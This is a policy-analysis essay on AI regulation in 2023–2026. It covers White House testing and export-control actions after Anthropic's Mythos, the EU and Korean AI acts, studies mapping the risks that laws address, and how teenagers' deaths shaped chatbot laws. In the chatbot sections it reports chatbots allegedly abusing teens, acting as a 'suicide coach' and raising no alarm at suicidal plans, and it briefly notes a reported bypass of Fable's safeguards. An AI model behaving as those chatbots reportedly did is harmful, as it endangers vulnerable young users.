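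Vance's change of tone, fourteen months after his Paris speech, is the most striking. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) report in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that a White House briefing helped to alarm him, and that he then held a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He warned them that cyberattacks using such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to protect. "We all need to work together on this," he said.

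In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that, according to sources at leading companies, they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models should have to go through a process to show they were safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

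Officials spent weeks on a milder plan, in which companies could volunteer their models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony when some invited executives were already on their way. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this to last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary testing would act as a licence in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

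The next day the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent supported government safety tests of AI models before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such measures, and its wording may have raised these figures, but the margins are wide. Anthropic and OpenAI had also indicated support for the plan, so only one faction of the industry was responsible for stopping it.

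Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a public ceremony. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* compares it with a leaked draft and finds the two largely similar, except that the testing period fell from 90 days to 30. On this evidence, three very well-connected opponents could delay the order by twelve days and shorten the testing period, but could not stop the order.

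Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence.

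Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, while Trump's is voluntary and selects models by their capabilities. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that capabilities are a sturdier basis for reviewing models, and using them does avoid a threshold that goes out of date. Trump's order probably had little immediate effect, since CSIS points out that the leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

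### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a binding export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a publicly released model of the same class. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer.

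Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed the directive was issued because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

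Security may not have been the only motive. In February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer, a technology analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether the decision reflected safety concerns or hostility.

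In May, Kahn noted that officials applied less scrutiny to GPT-5.5 than to Mythos, although it was almost as capable. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch only in July. Officials' worry about cyberattacks evidently extended beyond Anthropic. Still, the government sent Anthropic a legal order rather than a request, and their feud may well explain the difference.

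The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, even though none is a licence by itself, because companies will find it hard to refuse a polite request once the government has taken a rival's product off the market. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) likewise calls the result a "licensing system in disguise", and considers it worse than an open one because companies have almost no way to dispute a decision. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it rests on the treatment of two companies within a few weeks.

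The legal basis is also shaky. Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit for a model that people use over the internet. A Biden-era rule would have created a specific category for model weights, but Trump's own Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

The administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary testing in early August and kept it secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The June directive bound Anthropic while it was in force, but developers have no published rule they can follow to avoid another.

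### Public concern or officials' own assessments?

Most of the evidence suggests that officials' own fears drove the June actions. Bessent acted within days of the Mythos announcement, and Vance acted after a briefing. Bessent also complained privately that AI policy was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026). CSIS judges that policymakers' fears of the new models were the main reason for the order. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan cited Mythos as her reason for co-sponsoring a draft bill on frontier AI that June.

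The order's content also suggests that it was not a response to public opinion. Polls found Americans worried about jobs, children and data centres near their homes, but the order concentrates on cybersecurity. A president responding to those worries would presumably have addressed them. The government also kept its framework secret, which governments seeking credit with voters don't usually do.

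Public concern had some influence. Early in 2026, Republican officials feared that AI could become a political vulnerability, as CTech's *Trump's AI embrace faces backlash from his own base* reports. When the White House announced its framework for AI legislation, it acknowledged that "some Americans feel uncertain" about the technology, which City Journal interprets as a response to the backlash. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. All this made it politically safer for Trump to act. But large majorities had wanted regulation throughout 2025 and Washington had not provided it, and Bessent would surely have called in the bankers even if the public had been indifferent.

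Public pressure is a more likely explanation for what happened in the autumn. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Trump at first dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

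Three weeks later Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

This change, mostly in what Trump said, came amid heavy publicity and close to the midterm elections. Security officials probably played a part too, since Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead the task force. Still, on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

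## Which AI risks made it into enacted law between 2023 and 2026?

While the White House argued with AI companies about testing, legislatures passed laws on more familiar harms. The table gives the main binding rule on each of nine risks. Several of these risks also have dozens of smaller rules, mostly in US states, so picking the main one takes some judgement.

| Risk | Main enacted rule | Date | Whom it binds | What it does |
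|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed May 2025; platform duties from May 2026 | People who publish the images; online platforms | Bans publication without consent; platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Election deepfakes | South Korea's amended election law | Passed December 2023; in force January 2024 | Anyone campaigning | Bans realistic deepfakes in the 90 days before an election |
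| Chatbots and minors | California's SB 243 | Signed October 2025; in force January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Requires disclosure and a plan for handling suicidal users; creates liability |
| Discrimination in automated decisions | EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Enacted 2024; apply from December 2027 | Providers and users of AI in hiring, credit, education and similar areas | Requires risk management |
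| Privacy | EU AI Act, ban on untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases | In force February 2025 | Companies that sell or use such systems | Bans |
| Fraud | US ruling that robocall law covers AI voices | February 2024 | Callers | Bans calls made without consent; creates liability |
| Cyber and biological misuse | EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | In force August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Requires risk management and incident reports |
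| Loss of control | The same EU duties; California's SB 53 | SB 53 signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | EU: requires risk management; California: mainly requires disclosure |
| Job loss | Nothing comparable; New York's mass-layoff notices ask about automation | March 2025 | Larger employers | Requires disclosure |

The bans mostly cover conduct with an obvious victim, such as publishing a fake nude of someone. Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks, keep documents and report incidents, but none of these laws requires them to get a licence before training or releasing a model. On job loss, New York officials added a question to the layoff form that employers already had to file, but the answer does not affect whether the layoffs go ahead.

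Sexual deepfakes have the most complete set of rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, but not the companies whose software makes them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems that providers intend for this purpose, and also ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

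Laws on election deepfakes are less secure. Congress has not passed one, but more than two dozen US states have, and most of these state laws require a label rather than ban the content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it restricted free speech and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability.

The rule on fraud required no new legislation because the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, decided that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices. This decision is weaker than a statute because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that district courts may interpret that law for themselves. Most other AI fraud falls under ordinary fraud law, which applies whatever tools the fraudster uses.

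American states have mostly continued to write separate laws for separate harms. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found at least a dozen states considering bills on chatbots in 2026 and at least a dozen considering bills on algorithmic pricing. *AI Law Center* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Orrick, counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous issue, on subjects including companion chatbots, deepfake penalties and health insurers' use of AI.

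### The EU AI Act after the omnibus

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the European Parliament added in 2023, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights arising from the abilities of the most advanced models.

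The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new statute. These powers partly answer the complaint that computing thresholds go out of date, if the Commission uses them.

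Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to comply and names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties.

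Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The omnibus did not change these dates.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

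The official reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late. The standards really were behind schedule. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) also describes them as unfinished and at risk of delay, though most of these researchers work for Siemens, which has to comply with the act.

As a result, the act's duties for general-purpose models, though a late addition to the bill, started to apply 28 months before the original rules on uses such as hiring and credit will apply.

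Some high-risk systems will be exempt even after the new deadline. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. One of the omnibus's provisions on discrimination applies without the delay. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, in more circumstances to find and correct bias in their systems, but doesn't require them to look for it.

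The effect of the high-risk rules, once they apply, is also debatable. Schnitzer and colleagues broke them down into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted by purpose. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most obliged companies to set up procedures or keep documents. A regulator or a court may need those documents to establish what went wrong, but a company could satisfy many of the requirements without making its system any fairer.

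Colorado's AI Act, the best-known American law on the subject, has also been slow to take effect. As first passed in May 2024, it required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed it, and the state's attorney general was still proposing rules to "clarify and implement" it in August 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Discrimination is probably the risk with the widest gap between what enacted laws require and what companies have actually had to do.

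### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry by supporting research, data centres and small companies. The rest resembles a lighter version of the EU's AI Act.

Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and must label realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loans, must have a risk management plan, human supervision and a way to explain results to users. Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor safety incidents. The government set the threshold for these models at 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European figure.

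The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, a government order to correct a violation would matter more than the fine. The act is still binding, and it includes a duty covering frontier models that the US Congress has never enacted.

### What the MIT mapping measures

A table of main rules leaves out hundreds of smaller documents. The most systematic evidence on those comes from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, executive orders and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified more than 1,000 of AGORA's documents by how far they cover 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to the welfare of AI systems.

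A language model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 on each risk. A document gets a 1 if it never mentions the risk, a 2 if it mentions the risk briefly with no specific measures, and a 3 if it describes clear measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then used the best model for the whole archive.

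*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The most frequently mentioned risk was the vulnerability of AI systems to attack (332 documents), followed by governance failures (267), unreliable performance (261) and competitive racing (251). No document mentioned AI welfare, and only nine mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. Sixteen documents mentioned the devaluation of human work and creativity, but none of them proposed detailed measures. Thirty-six mentioned inequality and worse jobs.

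Discrimination appeared in 87 documents, 37 of which covered it in detail. AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, appeared in 38, ten of which covered it in detail. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described real measures.

Most of these documents are not laws. In the full archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43 percent of the "hard law" documents, a label that covers bills that would be binding if they passed, had been enacted. Another 46 percent were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. Hung and colleagues do not separate enacted from unenacted documents in their counts, and they describe their measure as documentary attention. A risk can therefore score high because members of Congress keep introducing bills about it that fail. Of the American federal rules in the table above, only the TAKE IT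 DOWN Act is a new statute.

Even the enacted documents can be trivial. One that took 664 days to pass concerns a hydrology research fellowship and names AI as a possible research topic. The study weights every document equally, so this one counts as much as a major executive order.

The numbers are rough for other reasons too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document uses the vocabulary of governance, and an earlier version said that the model misinterpreted "governance failure" too badly for that category to be reliable. The federal counts for fraud (160) and for cyberattacks and weapons (112) may be swapped, because an appendix to the paper prints each definition under the other's name. The gap between 332 documents and nine is too large for such errors to explain, but small differences in rank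 mean little.

AGORA also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, which matters a lot for banks. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, whose median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks. For every broad type of risk, fewer than 30 percent of the documents mention the sector. But banks already have to follow detailed rules on fraud, lending and security, so the small share of AI documents that mention finance is weak evidence that banks are unregulated.

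The researchers suggest that risks are more likely to get detailed treatment when they fit a category that regulators already handle, such as privacy or computer security. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that scored 21 policy instruments, reached a similar conclusion and found almost no coverage of how to monitor models for deceptive behaviour. The post is weaker evidence than the larger study, but the researchers' explanation also fits the table, where new law on fraud came from an old statute on phone calls.

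### News coverage compared with the law

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applies the same MIT categories to news coverage, which allows a rough comparison. It covers English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 36,793 descriptions of harm in 12,385 articles and sorted them into the seven broad groups that contain the 24 risks.

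In the United States, 37 percent of these articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, more than any other category of risk. Misuse by malicious people came second, at 31 percent. Discrimination and toxic content, the safety and failures of AI systems, and misinformation each appeared in about 20 percent. Privacy and security received little coverage in any of the six countries, and the effects of relying too much on AI received the least.

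The clearest mismatch is over the economy. Inequality and job quality appear in about 5 percent of the federal documents, and there is almost no binding law on job loss. The gap may be smaller than it looks, though, because the socioeconomic group of risks also includes competitive racing and governance failure, which federal documents mention often. The news study does not report how many of its articles were about jobs.

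Security, by contrast, is the most common risk in federal documents but was a minor theme in the news. One likely reason is that officials write many of these documents for other officials. Public administration and national security each appear in more than half of the documents, and an agency that buys AI systems has to worry about hackers even if newspapers rarely cover the threat.

The law matches the news best on misuse, including fake sexual images and cloned voices, which are now covered by specific rules. Discrimination also attracts attention, but from people who want different things. Allaham and colleagues found that it appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 25 percent of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets described chatbots biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones described mortgage software that rejected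 Black and Hispanic applicants and other people of colour. A legislator would need two different laws to address both complaints. In July 2025 Trump responded to the complaint about bias against conservatives with an order against "woke AI" that limits which models federal agencies may buy.

Only about 9 percent of articles in the six countries covered overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, but this is weak evidence that legislators acted on chatbots without much press attention. The sample ends in October 2024, before most of the reporting on teenagers and companion chatbots, and the main laws came a year or more later. The researchers could also read only articles outside paywalls, so their figures may not reflect coverage in the papers that officials read.

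Existential risk has led to more legislation than its place in the news would suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that it ranked fifth of six risk categories in news coverage across 27 countries, ahead of only environmental risk. Yet the EU, South Korea, California and New York all have binding rules for the most powerful models, and the European code explicitly mentions loss of control. Specialists had worked for years on model testing and incident reporting, so legislators had existing work to draw on. Job loss worried far more people, but there was much less agreement on what a law against it would require.

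## Do stories of concrete harm move legislators more than warnings of catastrophe?

Many campaigners believe that one grieving parent at a hearing does more to change the law than a hundred scientists warning about extinction. The table of enacted laws gives this view some support, since the outright bans mostly concern harms with an obvious victim. But the emotional power of the story is only one of several reasons such a harm might lead to a law.

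One reason stories of concrete harm move legislators is what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. People often give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones, although a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that the average effect was very small. The other reasons have more to do with law and politics. Concrete harms usually have a clear culprit and often fit an existing law, as AI-voiced robocalls did. The remedy can also be narrow, which gives companies little reason to organise against it. Warnings about losing control of AI have none of these advantages.

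If legislators need to see a victim before they act, they may not regulate frontier AI until a disaster happens. If they mainly need a modest remedy and weak opposition, a modest bill on catastrophic risk could pass without a disaster, and a strict bill could fail even if there were many victims.

### From fake nudes to a federal crime

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, learned that a classmate had used AI to turn her photos into fake nudes and posted them on Snapchat. The same month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her New Jersey high school had made similar images. Both girls campaigned for legislation with their mothers. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got more than 45 million views before the platform removed it.

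The Swift images got far more attention, but the bill that followed them did not become law in that Congress. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims sue. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a separate bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in June 2024 with the support of Berry's and Mani's families. Cruz said Snapchat had left the images of Berry up for almost nine months, until his office called the company. The bill's best-known provision addresses such delays by setting a 48-hour deadline for removing images.

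The Senate passed the Take It Down Act in December 2024. Congressional leaders also put it in a year-end spending deal, which collapsed for unrelated reasons. The Senate passed it again, unanimously, on 13 February 2025, and the House followed on 28 April (Privacy Daily, *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*, 2025). The House vote was 409 to 2, with two Republicans opposed (CBS News, *House passes "Take it Down Act"*). Trump signed it on 19 May. The first lady, Melania Trump, began promoting the bill in March, after both Senate votes, so her support probably helped in the House but can't explain the bill's success in the Senate.

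People who knowingly publish such images without consent can now get up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove copies, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties.

Chow (2025), writing in TIME, called the act the first major law on harm caused by AI. It was also easy to write, because Congress was extending a familiar offence. Almost forty states had already legislated against online abuse, according to Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law, Introducing Landmark Federal Protections* (2025). Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok supported the bill. Privacy and encryption advocates raised the main objections. They worried that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline and that the duty might reach encrypted services, but they persuaded almost nobody in Congress. Because the bill had all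 these advantages, we can't tell from this case how much the girls' stories contributed.

### Chatbots and the deaths of two teenagers

Chatbots are a better test, because the victims were just as sympathetic but companies had much more to lose. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Fortune (2025) reports that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over what she described as the chatbot's emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with him. In January 2025, California state senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia supported it.

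Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide that April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT many times. His parents sued OpenAI in August. SB 243 already existed, so his death can't have caused it. But the bill got more public attention after his case and after news about Meta chatbots having "romantic" conversations with children, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Kingdon described this sequence, in which a proposal already exists when events draw attention to it.

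In September, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Raine described how a homework helper had become a "suicide coach". Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October. The law requires chatbot companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to outside help, remind users that the responses are artificial, and take "reasonable measures" to keep sexually explicit content from children (CalMatters, 2025). People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

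Hours later Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to the legislature's analysis, *GOVERNOR'S VETO AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him, Tech Policy Press reports. Legislators and the governor had heard the same stories for both bills, but SB 243 let companies keep offering their chatbots to minors, while AB 1064 might have stopped them.

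Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that had championed AB 1064, merged its ballot initiative on children and AI with OpenAI's rival initiative in January 2026 (Common Sense Media (2026)). In April Adam's mother, Maria Raine, went to Sacramento to support two new bills, telling reporters that ChatGPT "knew he was suicidal with a plan and no alarm bells went off" (Wolffe, in The Sacramento Bee). One of them, SB 1119, became known as Adam's Law. Bauer-Kahan had accused OpenAI of lobbying against child-safety legislation in 2025, but by late August 2026 the company was writing to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill (OpenAI (2026)).

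Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must also assess risks before releasing a chatbot. The law requires much more than SB 243 did, and the family's campaign very likely helped. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to prefer a negotiated law, since it faced the family's lawsuit and a possible ballot measure written by someone else. Gizmodo covered reports that Sam Altman had tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed, but found it unclear whether he had affected the text.

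Other states moved quickly too. Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven with chatbot laws by June 2026, and a twelfth, Hawaii, had sent a bill to its governor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year, so most bills fail even on this subject. All of the enacted laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal users, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Most also restrict sexual content for minors.

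Companies' help with drafting may be one reason for the resemblance. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes near-identical state bills that limited victims' ability to sue. All but Georgia's also exempted web applications, which could cover popular chatbots from Meta and Google. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies were seeking exemptions for some of their key products. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using AI chatbots, testified against a Colorado bill. A campaigner who testified with her called the bill "worse than doing nothing" (Slow Tech Revolution's *When "Child Safety" Protects Big Tech Instead*). The parents' stories put chatbots on the agenda, but the parents had much less control over what the laws required.

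Vivid stories may also make bad laws easier to pass. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, describes a "legislative reflex" to protect children from each new technology, and warns that age checks and blanket bans would cut them off from useful tools. Ambrose's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gets some funding from technology companies. But in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often opposes those companies, also objects to one of the federal proposals.

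Congress had more difficulty legislating on chatbots than on deepfakes. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a broad package that would require parental controls for chatbots. Senators from both parties opposed it because they wanted platforms to have a "duty of care", a stronger legal obligation to prevent harm (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). No agreed version seems to have reached the president by early December.

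Chatbots therefore fall between deepfakes and catastrophic risk on most of the conditions that might make a law easier to pass.

| Condition | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots and minors | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Named teenagers | Named teenagers | None yet |
| Culprit | The person who posts the image; a platform that leaves it up | The chatbot's operator, which may dispute that it caused the harm | Hard to name in advance |
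| Existing law | Many state laws on intimate images | Negligence and product liability, with little precedent for chatbots | Very little |
| Remedy | Delete the image | Anything from reminders to a ban for minors | Disclosure, audits or licences |
| Organised opposition | Mostly privacy groups | Technology companies, against the stricter bills | Technology companies and investors, against the stricter bills |
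| Result in the US | Near-unanimous federal law | Laws in about a dozen states | Laws in a few states |

The victims in the first two columns were equally real, so the difference between a 409–2 vote and a stalemate must have another cause, most likely the remedy and the opposition to it.

### An experiment on 7,300 state legislators

Case studies can't separate the effect of a story from everything that happened alongside it. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tried to isolate that effect in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They describe the work in an article for the London School of Economics.

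Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. An email either told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or just described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and social effects. The competition story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Every email invited the legislator to a December webinar on AI. The researchers recorded who clicked the links, who registered and who attended.

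Stories raised engagement by 34 percent compared with the basic email, and expert information by 28 percent, according to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were at least as effective as expertise, which surprised them given how technical the subject is. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, among both Republicans and Democrats. Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

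The results give campaigners a reason to tell stories, but they don't show that stories lead to laws. Clicking on a link takes a legislator almost no effort, and an aide may have done it. The percentages are also relative to the response to the basic email, so the number of extra legislators may have been small. None of the emails warned of catastrophe, so the experiment didn't test whether Adam Raine's story would move legislators more than a warning about extinction. The results are also slight evidence against the identifiable victim effect, since emails about economic competition, which has no obvious victim, did as well as those about ethical harms.

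A Danish experiment also suggests that politicians want more than anecdotes. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 political candidates, offering each a report on one kind of information. Candidates were most interested in statistics about a problem and evidence of public opinion, and less interested in news stories and the attention of rival parties, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*.

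Stories may have more effect on the public, who can then pressure legislators. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment on climate policy with about 6,000 people. Learning about a major climate law did not make them more likely to take part in climate advocacy. But a short fictional film about campaigners increased the number who looked for information about climate marches by 54 percent and donations to lobbying groups by 19 percent. If stories about AI work similarly, the Raine family's most important audience may have been other parents.

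### Catastrophic risk without a catastrophe

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis is that legislators have passed laws on catastrophic risk without any victims to cite. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

In California, bills on catastrophic risk and bills on concrete harm followed a similar path. Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later with Anthropic's support. He vetoed AB 1064 in 2025 and signed SB 1119 a year later with OpenAI's support. One governor and four bills are a small sample, but the presence of a victim made less difference than one would expect if legislators mainly responded to stories. A leading developer's willingness to accept the bill seems to have mattered more.

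A victim may still affect how strong a law is. SB 243 lets people who were harmed sue the company, while only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. It's natural to give injured people a right to sue when some of them are at the hearing. Courts can also act on a concrete harm before legislators do, but nobody can sue over harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly over a gunman who allegedly sought advice from ChatGPT before a fatal shooting.

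### Do concrete stories crowd out larger risks?

If legislators have limited time, each hearing on chatbots might replace one on frontier AI. A politician who has voted for a child-safety bill can also tell voters that AI is now regulated. No published experiment seems to have tested whether focusing on concrete harms makes legislators pay less attention to catastrophic risks. Most of the research concerns the opposite worry, which the AI Now Institute shares, that talk of extinction distracts from current harms.

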